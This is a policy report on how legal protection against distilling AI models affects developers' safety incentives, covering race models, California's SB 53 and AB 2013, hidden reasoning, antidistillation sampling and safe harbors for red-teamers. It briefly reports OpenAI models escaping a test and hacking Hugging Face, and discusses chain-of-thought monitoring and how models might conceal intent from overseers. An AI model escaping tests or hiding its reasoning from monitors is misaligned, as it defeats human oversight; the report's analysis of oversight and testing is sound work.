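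The companies bear the cost of accidents, such as a chatbot giving a traveler bad legal advice. Each company's accident cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety training data, b is how costly a lack of training is, β is how quickly training helps, and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. More safety training always lowers this cost, but by less each time.

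Tsoy found that competition generally pushes the companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The developer, however, may invest too little, because its training benefits every company and the fees return only part of that benefit. A legal minimum for safety raised investment but also reduced profits, which might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

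Tsoy's main model has one developer and no distillers. If a company could threaten to switch to a cheap distilled copy, it would presumably bargain for a lower fee, and the developer would recover even less of what its safety training is worth. Protection would strengthen the developer's position and might make a strict legal minimum easier to afford. However, Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, the risks developers mention most when they ask for protection.

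### What a month of testing costs

The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A developer finishes training a model at month 0 and spends d months testing it before release. An independent rival, which doesn't use distillation, will have an equally good model at month A. A distiller can begin only when the developer releases the model, and catches up c months later. The developer's lead ends when either of them arrives:

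lead time = min(A − d, c)

Suppose an independent rival would catch up at month 12 (A = 12), a distiller needs four months after release to catch up (c = 4), and each month of lead is worth $100 million. If the developer releases immediately, the distiller catches up at month 4 and the lead is worth $400 million. If the developer tests for six months first, the distiller catches up at month 10 and the lead is still worth $400 million, because the distiller can't start until the release. The developer could test for eight months before the independent rival began to shorten its lead.

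Now suppose the law makes distillation impossible. Without testing, the developer leads for 12 months and earns $1.2 billion. Six months of testing costs it half of that, $600 million. The remaining $600 million is still more than the $400 million it earned with distillers around.

In this example, protection gives the developer more money but also raises the cost of testing from nothing to $100 million a month. A developer committed to six months of testing can afford it more easily under protection, but one that tests only while each month saves more than it costs will test less. Suppose six successive months of testing would save the second developer $150 million, $120 million, $90 million, $60 million, $30 million and $10 million in accidents, lawsuits and lost customers. It would test for all six months without protection but only two with it, because the third month would save $90 million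 and cost $100 million.

This result depends on the rival being independent. Suppose the rival due at month 12 gets there partly by distilling the developer's earlier models, and would need until month 18 without them. Protection then gives the developer an 18-month lead. Each month of testing still costs $100 million, but after six months of testing the developer leads for 12 months and earns $1.2 billion. If the rival could never catch up without distilling, testing would delay the developer's income without shortening its lead. Protection therefore helps safety most when the nearest follower depends heavily on distillation. The evidence on Chinese models suggests that distillation gives their developers only a limited boost.

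A US frontier developer's nearest rival is usually another US frontier developer. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as writing that these companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the independent rival arrives at month 3, it arrives before the distiller, who needs four months after release. Each month of testing then costs $100 million until the lead is gone, whether or not the law stops distillation.

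| Situation | Lead without testing | Lead after six months of testing | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival at month 12, distillation possible | 4 months | 4 months | None |
| Rival at month 12, distillation impossible | 12 months | 6 months | $600 million |
| Rival slowed to month 18, distillation impossible | 18 months | 12 months | $600 million |
| Rival at month 3, with or without distillation | 3 months | None, since the rival releases first | $300 million |

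The example oversimplifies by treating the distiller's model as equal to the original. Distilled models usually remain somewhat behind, so customers who need the best model would stay with the developer after month 4. The developer would therefore lose some income by testing for longer, even with distillers around.

### A race with a disaster at the end

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first very powerful AI and leaves out income. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

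Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, and its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ. If the runner-up doesn't try, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. The gamble is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to:

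s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as Δ/e without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. When e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team could have. If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger usually increases when teams know more about capabilities.

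The model seems to support protection against distillation, because distillation narrows the leader's advantage. Distillation can affect the next race even though it happens after a release. Epoch AI observes that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a company catch up, which can make it easier to overtake the rival later.

Protection can also raise e, which measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. If the law keeps followers from learning from the winner's model, coming second becomes worse. Sanctions and lawsuits may also increase hostility between the countries involved. If protection raises the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raises e from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level stays at 0.4 despite the larger lead.

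The model describes a race that ends when somebody wins, whereas commercial developers release one AI system after another. It fits best if developers believe that the first company to make a particular advance will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. If they expect many rounds, falling behind in one matters less, and they are less tempted to skip precautions.

### Reverse engineering and the incentive to invest

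Economists have spent much longer studying the related question of when copying discourages investment so much that the law should restrict it. Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002) argue in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* that manufacturers usually don't need protection from reverse engineering, because it takes time and costs money. The delay gives the innovator time to earn back its research costs before it faces competition, while the expense keeps some competitors out and encourages others to buy a license instead.

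They compare a rule that allows reverse engineering with one that bans it. Allowing it weakens the incentive to innovate, though the incentive generally remains adequate, and leads to lower prices and more follow-on innovation. A ban strengthens the incentive, possibly too much, and would in effect give companies permanent rights over inventions they never patented.

Samuelson and Scotchmer make an exception for copying that is very cheap and fast, such as plug molding, the boat-hull technique at issue in *Bonito Boats*. The Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban on plug molding, but they think a limited ban could make economic sense if copying destroyed the incentive to design new hulls. They say it should cover only future designs that show some creativity, and last only long enough for designers to recover their costs. Florida's law met none of these conditions, and even protected a hull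 that Bonito had been selling for years.

Distillation is somewhere between taking a machine apart and molding a hull. Samuelson and Scotchmer divide a competitor's work into four stages, and the early ones are very fast in distillation:

- **Noticing the product.** When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.
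- **Extracting the know-how.** The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba took 45 days.
- **Building a competing product.** The distiller still has to filter the data, train its own model and run reinforcement learning, which Lambert thinks account for most of the work.
- **Entering the market.** A company can publish a model's weights within hours of finishing it.

Unlike a plug mold, which produces an identical hull, distillation produces a different and usually weaker model and requires a good deal of engineering by the distiller. US developers have also kept their lead so far. Epoch AI puts the average gap between US and Chinese models at seven months. IAPS cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic have spent over $18 billion since 2024 on computing for research and development. This suggests that distillation has not yet destroyed the incentive to build frontier models, although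 the two companies might have spent more without it.

Legal protection against distillation raises a developer's return on everything customers pay for, but does little to encourage safety work that mainly benefits outsiders. Much of the benefit of preventing a cyberattack or an epidemic goes to people who never bought the product. Samuelson and Scotchmer ask whether an innovator can recover its costs. A developer recovers costs by selling what customers want, so being able to recover them does not guarantee an adequate incentive to make its models safe.

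If Congress wanted to restrict distillation, Samuelson and Scotchmer's reasoning would support a short ban on using a new model's answers to train rival models, rather than a lasting property right in those answers. Congress took a similar approach to computer chips in 1984. It banned cloning but let competitors study a chip's design and reuse what they learned, provided they did enough engineering of their own to create a new chip. Sokhansanj, who opposes new rights in outputs, points out that AI developers have benefited from open-source software and published research, and argues that letting them stop others from learning from their work in turn would concentrate power further.

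### What developers have said about their competitors

Developers' safety policies already take rivals' behavior into account. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

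A distilled model could trigger this clause if it were capable enough and had weak safeguards. Preventing distillation would then help keep OpenAI's own safeguards in place. But the clause does not mention distillation, and a model that a rival had trained independently could trigger it just as easily.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such commitments made little sense while competitors were moving ahead. In the revised policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. *Time* reported that Anthropic would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

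A company's promise to slow down only when it leads connects lead time to safety more directly than anything in OpenAI's framework, because the promise has no effect unless the company is ahead. Stopping Chinese distillation might keep DeepSeek further behind Anthropic, but it would not keep OpenAI or Google behind Anthropic.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down without legal protection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is half of a three-month lead. According to Lotz, the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei also proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on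 AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier.

The delay is the clearest case of a developer spending time on both protection and safety, but the protection was against theft of the weights, which distillers do not access. Anthropic's February post on distillation describes heavy investment in detecting distillers and does not discuss how distillation affects its safety budget. Its May policy paper comes closest to connecting the two by arguing that close competition discourages precautions and that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. However, Anthropic did not promise in the paper to use any of that lead for testing. No frontier developer appears to have committed to a particular amount of safety work in return for protection.

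Amodei's argument for slowing down also weakens the case that protection has to come first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers people who fear that China would catch up by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. In May Anthropic had warned that Chinese developers were close enough to endanger such precautions. Both positions can be true if the lead is large enough for a short delay but not a long one, but neither Anthropic nor Amodei has said publicly how much delay a given lead would allow.

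Rules that apply to every developer could reduce the lead time lost to testing without any change in the law on distillation. In the lead-time example, suppose a law makes the independent rival test for d months too. The rival then arrives at month A + d, and the developer's lead is min(A + d − d, c), or min(A, c). Testing no longer shortens the developer's lead, whether or not distillation is possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes this argument in words, saying that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. Some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support because they are legally difficult.

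Anthropic now plans to wait voluntarily for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The example would predict this difference, because a company loses ground to its rivals if it waits alone but not if they all have to wait. However, a US law would not bind a Chinese rival, so testing would again mean losing ground once that rival became the closest competitor.

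Developers also have reasons to spend on safety that do not depend on distillation. Amodei says he has told new employees to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the same practices. He admits that this influence works best for a leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The influence also depends on rivals copying the practices, so legal protection that covered safety methods as well as a model's skills could slow their spread.

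Liability also gives developers a reason to spend on safety. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety laws. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but thinks it is not enough on its own. In the example, higher liability would increase the savings from each month of testing. If the third month saved $110 million instead of $90 million, the protected developer would test for three months instead of two.

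### Protection in return for safety research

A government could also make protection conditional on safety work, as the United States has done with medicines for children since 1997. Companies had tested most drugs only on adults, because children were a small market and trials involving them were difficult, so doctors often had to guess the dose for a child. Now a company that completes the studies in children that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requests gets six more months before generic versions can compete. It gets the extension whether or not the drug turns out to work in children, so it has no financial reason to hide a bad result from the FDA.

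The extra months cover all sales of the drug, including sales to adults, so the reward is very large for popular medicines. Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007) examined nine drugs in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program*. The studies cost a median of $12.3 million, and the median net benefit to the company was $134.3 million, with results ranging from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. Sinha, Najafzadeh and colleagues (2018) studied 54 drugs and found a median cost of $36.4 million and a median net return of $176 million.

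The program produced studies that companies had little other reason to do. Trials of the epilepsy drug gabapentin, for example, showed that children under five needed higher doses for their weight and that some children became hostile. But patients and insurers paid for the program through six more months of high prices, and the reward depended on a drug's sales, not on how much children needed the research. Benjamin, Smith and colleagues (2006) found that publication was also poor at first, as only 45% of the studies completed between 1998 and 2004 had appeared in medical journals. In 2003 Congress also began requiring companies to study certain new drugs in children.

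An equivalent for AI might offer a developer extra months in which nobody may train a rival on its model's answers, if it completes tests chosen by a body such as CAISI and publishes the results. In the lead-time example, suppose the offer delays distillers by six more months, so that c rises from 4 to 10. A developer that did the tests after release would lead for ten months instead of four and gain $600 million. If the rule required six months of testing before release, the independent rival would end the lead after six months and the developer would gain only $200 million. Most pediatric studies avoid this problem because companies do them while the drug is on sale to adults. Safety testing often has to come before release to be useful, so the reward would be smallest for the most important tests.

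The AI version would also be harder to enforce. The FDA decides which generic drugs can enter the US market, so the original drug's maker doesn't have to find and sue each imitator during the extra months. No US agency approves AI models before release, and a company in Hangzhou can publish its model's weights without permission. The reward would therefore help developers against competitors US courts can reach, but do almost nothing against the companies they complain about most.

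A developer will do extra research to earn protection only if it does not already have that protection. If Congress first banned distillation unconditionally, it would therefore have much less to offer in exchange for safety work later.

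## How protecting models limits outside scrutiny

A developer may overlook a flaw in its own model, or find one and keep quiet about it. Outside researchers, journalists and government testers catch some of these flaws, but they need access to the model and some idea of how the developer built it. Measures that keep distillers out often keep these people out too.

### Secrets and safety reports

A company has a trade secret only if it takes reasonable measures to keep it, so publishing a method gives up the claim. A developer might invent a filter that reliably spots questions about making viruses more dangerous. If it explains the filter in a paper, every rival may use it, which improves safety but weakens the developer's legal position. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to cut the explanation, even if its engineers want to share it. There can also be a better reason for secrecy, because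 a full description helps people who want to get past the filter.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) lets AI developers redact the safety documents it requires them to publish, where this is needed to protect trade secrets. The act covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, these large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that redacts any of this must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five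 years.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use in-house. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

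Developers can report trade secrets confidentially without losing legal protection, because the officials who receive them must keep them secret. But outsiders then have to rely on those officials. SB 53 doesn't require any agency to routinely check whether redactions are justified, and its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

Employees can check more than officials can, and federal trade secret law protects anyone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Poor safety practice often breaks no law, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. An engineer at one of these developers who reports that it skipped a test promised in its framework is therefore reporting a suspected violation.

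Companies were unsure at first how to comply with the law without exposing secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Martinez, in a law review article, adds that when the secrets belong to a developer's suppliers, the developer may break a confidentiality agreement if it redacts too little and risks a penalty if it redacts too much.

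Even so, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued fuller safety frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached, though some lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. SB 53 may explain only part of this change, since Anthropic endorsed it and the largest developers were already publishing much of what it requires.

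The definition of a reportable incident in California's SB 53 has mattered more than the redactions. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, but the act did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The act mostly requires reports of incidents that kill or injure people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI, which had opposed the act, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

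Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish annual summaries of incident reports, leaving out trade secrets. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents and to build up its capacity to evaluate models. New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to California's.

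### xAI's suit over training data

California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no redaction clause. Since 1 January 2026, anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians has had to publish a high-level summary of its training data. The 12 required topics include the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, and whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated. A company that distilled a rival's model by training on its answers would presumably have to say that it used synthetic data, although the law doesn't clearly require it to name that model.

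xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It called its datasets trade secrets that are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that California was taking its property without compensation, forcing it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend California's AI training data law in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him as faulting xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI’s bid to block California AI training data law*, he also found the trade secret claim too abstract, a difficulty that a developer suing a distiller would also face.

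xAI's competitors had also weakened its case. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries, and that OpenAI's was particularly general. If California accepts such summaries, xAI will struggle to show that compliance reveals anything valuable. xAI itself has posted one, and a brief supporting the law argues that this did its business no apparent harm (the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026)).

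The main precedent on trade secrets as property is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which Monsanto objected to a federal law that let officials disclose health and safety data it had submitted about its pesticides. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, but held that a company has no reasonable expectation of secrecy if it submits data knowing the disclosure rules. Only data submitted while the law promised confidentiality could support a claim. AB 2013 reaches back to models released since January 2022, more than two years before its enactment, and Sokhansanj thinks this could strengthen xAI's argument. He describes SB 53's redactions as a safety valve against such claims.

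The First Amendment argument is the larger threat to outside scrutiny. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech and asked whether the state had a substantial interest in them. xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also undo SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws, while a ruling based on trade secrets would threaten them less. An opponent of the suit told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was probably low.

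The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

Researchers who support the law say they can't properly assess a model without basic facts about its training data. Undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, where a model has already seen the test questions (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by the US advocacy group CAIDP, argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with biological and chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done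 so. A high-level summary would rarely settle that question, though a confidential report to a regulator could go into more detail.

### Hidden reasoning

Lawsuits offer developers little protection against distillers, so developers also use technical measures. Savani, Trockman and colleagues observe in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) that the threat of distillation gives developers a reason to withhold token probabilities and to summarize a model's reasoning instead of showing it.

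A model's written reasoning is useful to safety researchers because it sometimes reveals an intention that the final answer conceals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that reading it gives overseers a valuable but fragile way to catch misbehavior. Developers have made different choices about showing this reasoning.

| Model | What users saw at release | Reasons the developer gave |
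|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (September 2024) | A summary written by a model | User experience, competitive advantage, and keeping the reasoning useful for monitoring |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Everything | DeepSeek invited others to distill it |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Everything | Trust, and the benefit to alignment research |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | Short reasoning in full, long reasoning summarized | Preventing misuse |

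OpenAI's point about monitoring is a serious argument for hiding a model's reasoning from ordinary users. If the public could read the reasoning, a developer would want to train the model to keep it polite and free of alarming remarks, and the reasoning would then reveal less about what the model was doing. But this doesn't justify hiding it from evaluators who agree to keep it confidential.

Shortly after releasing o1, OpenAI emailed users who had tried to extract the model's reasoning and threatened to cut off their access. According to Ars Technica, one of them was Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla program that pays people to find flaws in AI models, and he complained that the warning hindered his safety testing. His prompts must have looked to OpenAI much like those of someone trying to distill the model.

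### Identity checks and country blocks

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government-issued ID from a supported country before they could use certain models. One ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to any company majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever it is based. After the distillation campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, Anthropic also tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programs, because distillers had often used these routes to open false accounts. Students and independent security researchers therefore face closer checks as a result of efforts to stop distillers.

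These controls also have a safety benefit, because the same check stops criminals who want help with hacking. Researchers backed by a university can usually pass it, but researchers in China, or those who need anonymity to see how a model treats an ordinary user, often can't.

### Antidistillation sampling

A developer can also alter the answers themselves. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University, changes how a model chooses each token so that its reasoning stays useful to the reader but a student model trained on it performs worse.

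The developer doesn't know what the distiller's student looks like, so it uses a small stand-in model, the proxy. It first calculates the direction in which to adjust the proxy's weights to make it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. It then keeps two copies, the original proxy and one nudged slightly in that direction. If the nudged copy finds a token more likely than the original does, a student that learns that token will tend to move in the harmful direction. The difference, divided by the size of the nudge, is a penalty score Δ. The teacher then chooses each token x with a probability proportional to

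exp( log p(x)/τ + λΔ(x) )

where p(x) is the teacher's own probability, τ (the temperature) controls how varied its choices are, and λ controls how much the developer cares about harming students. When λ is 0, the teacher writes normally.

Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives "so" a probability of 50%, "thus" 45% and all other tokens combined 5%. If λΔ is 0.7 for "thus" and 0 for everything else, the probability of "thus" rises to about 62%. A reader would barely notice, but the student learns from thousands of tokens of text full of such choices. The method adds little computation because it needs only two extra passes through the small proxy per token.

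Antidistillation sampling makes the model less accurate for customers. Savani and colleagues tested it with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, so the proxy and the student had different designs. They raised λ, which sets the strength of the protection, until training on the teacher's reasoning left the student worse than no training at all. At that setting the teacher still got 70% of problems right. Making the teacher's choices more random gave the same protection but cut its accuracy to 20%. The same teacher solves 92.8% of the MATH competition problems in ordinary testing. The conditions differ, so the gap between 92.8% and 70% is only a rough guide, but few paying customers would accept a loss of that size. A smaller λ reduces accuracy less but also gives less protection.

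A developer could avoid annoying most customers by altering only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. That would be worse for scrutiny, because evaluators, like distillers, send thousands of structured questions about a few skills. An evaluator who unknowingly received altered answers would underrate the model's abilities, including dangerous ones, and might mistake a strange step in its reasoning for a sign of misbehavior. Developers could prevent this by registering evaluators' accounts in advance, but that again raises the question of who gets to register.

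### A safe harbor for testers

Developers' terms of service ban many things that testers do, such as getting a model to produce harmful content. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce such terms, but say the terms still discourage good-faith research. A researcher who loses an account during a project has no practical remedy.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to make two commitments to protect researchers who red team their models, meaning they attack them to find weaknesses. First, developers would not sue researchers who test models in good faith and follow normal rules for reporting flaws, as many software companies already promise security researchers. Second, they would not suspend researchers' accounts for the same work. Universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers, so that developers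 would not choose their own critics, and researchers could appeal suspensions. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

A developer might fear that distillers would pose as researchers. The legal commitment carries little of this risk, because a court or the developer can later review what someone did, and a company that had collected millions of answers to train a product would not qualify. Protecting accounts from suspension is riskier, because a developer has to decide quickly whether to close one. Limiting the number of questions would help, because most safety tests need far fewer answers than distillation does.

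The strongest response has come from Europe. The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed, commits developers of the riskiest models to give independent evaluators free access, including to the model's raw reasoning and to a version with few safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who act in good faith and follow the developer's procedure for reporting flaws. But developers still assess the applications for access, and they can avoid these duties for a model similar to one already shown to be safe.

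US lawmakers have done less to support outside scrutiny. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety research from the federal law against bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, mainly because the researchers' obstacles were account bans and contract terms, not that law. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy tells prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the policy concerns security flaws, and it is unclear whether it covers tests for bias or dangerous advice. SB 53 requires developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it gives evaluators no right of access.

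Some developers make exceptions informally. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms, but told *Wired* that it would still let OpenAI run benchmarks and safety evaluations. Independent researchers have no guarantee of similar access.

### Foreign academics and H.R. 8283

H.R. 8283, the House bill on model theft, would add a government penalty to the risk of losing an account. If a team in Zurich tricked a US model into giving dangerous advice and published the transcripts, this would not be an extraction attack under the bill, because the team did not use the answers to build or improve another model.

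The result could change if the team trains a small model on the answers to learn whether the teacher's refusals survive distillation, because the bill doesn't require the new model to be a competitor. The team could then count as an attacker if it had opened a new account after a ban or if the developer's terms specifically prohibited such training. OpenAI's and Google's restrictions on training would not cover a small research model, but Anthropic's help page is broader, so the team would be at greater risk with Anthropic's models.

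As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill has no exemption for academics. It exempts training that the model's owner expressly authorizes or that falls within "a permitted exception", a phrase it doesn't define. Officials could therefore put the Zurich team on the bill's public list of attackers. They would have little reason to, but a university's lawyers might still advise the team against taking the risk. The research this could discourage includes the experiments needed to find out whether distillation removes safeguards.

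A blanket academic exemption would create a loophole, because a company could fund a university project like Shanghai Jiao Tong's distillation of o1 and collect the data. An exemption limited to small, published studies done through honest accounts would protect the Zurich team without helping a company that needs billions of tokens.

### Would stronger law open models up?

*The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights* (Lemley, 2008) makes the best case that legal protection can reduce secrecy. It argues that companies that can't rely on the law spend more on security and share less with outsiders. A developer confident that a court would punish a leak could more safely show its model's raw reasoning to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement.

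Stronger legal protection may not be enough to persuade a developer to show a model's full reasoning to the public. Suppose that showing it would bring in $20 million from customers, and that a distiller's use of it would cost the developer $100 million. If the chance of distillation is 60%, the expected loss is $60 million, so the developer hides the reasoning. If stronger law cuts the chance to 40%, the expected loss is $40 million, which is still more than the revenue. The law would have to bring the chance below 20% to change the decision, and the companies that developers complain about most are the hardest for US law to reach.

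Some legal protections reward secrecy more than others. Trade secret law is most useful for material that a developer withholds from every customer, so strengthening it would make hidden reasoning more valuable as a legal asset. H.R. 8283 similarly protects only models whose owners keep the weights private. Penalties for false accounts do not depend on secrecy, so a developer could rely on them and still publish its safety methods in full.

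Stronger legal protection for models would therefore probably lead developers to share more with evaluators they choose, but little more with anyone else. Lawmakers who want wider access would have to require it, as SB 53 does for risk assessments and the EU code does for raw reasoning.
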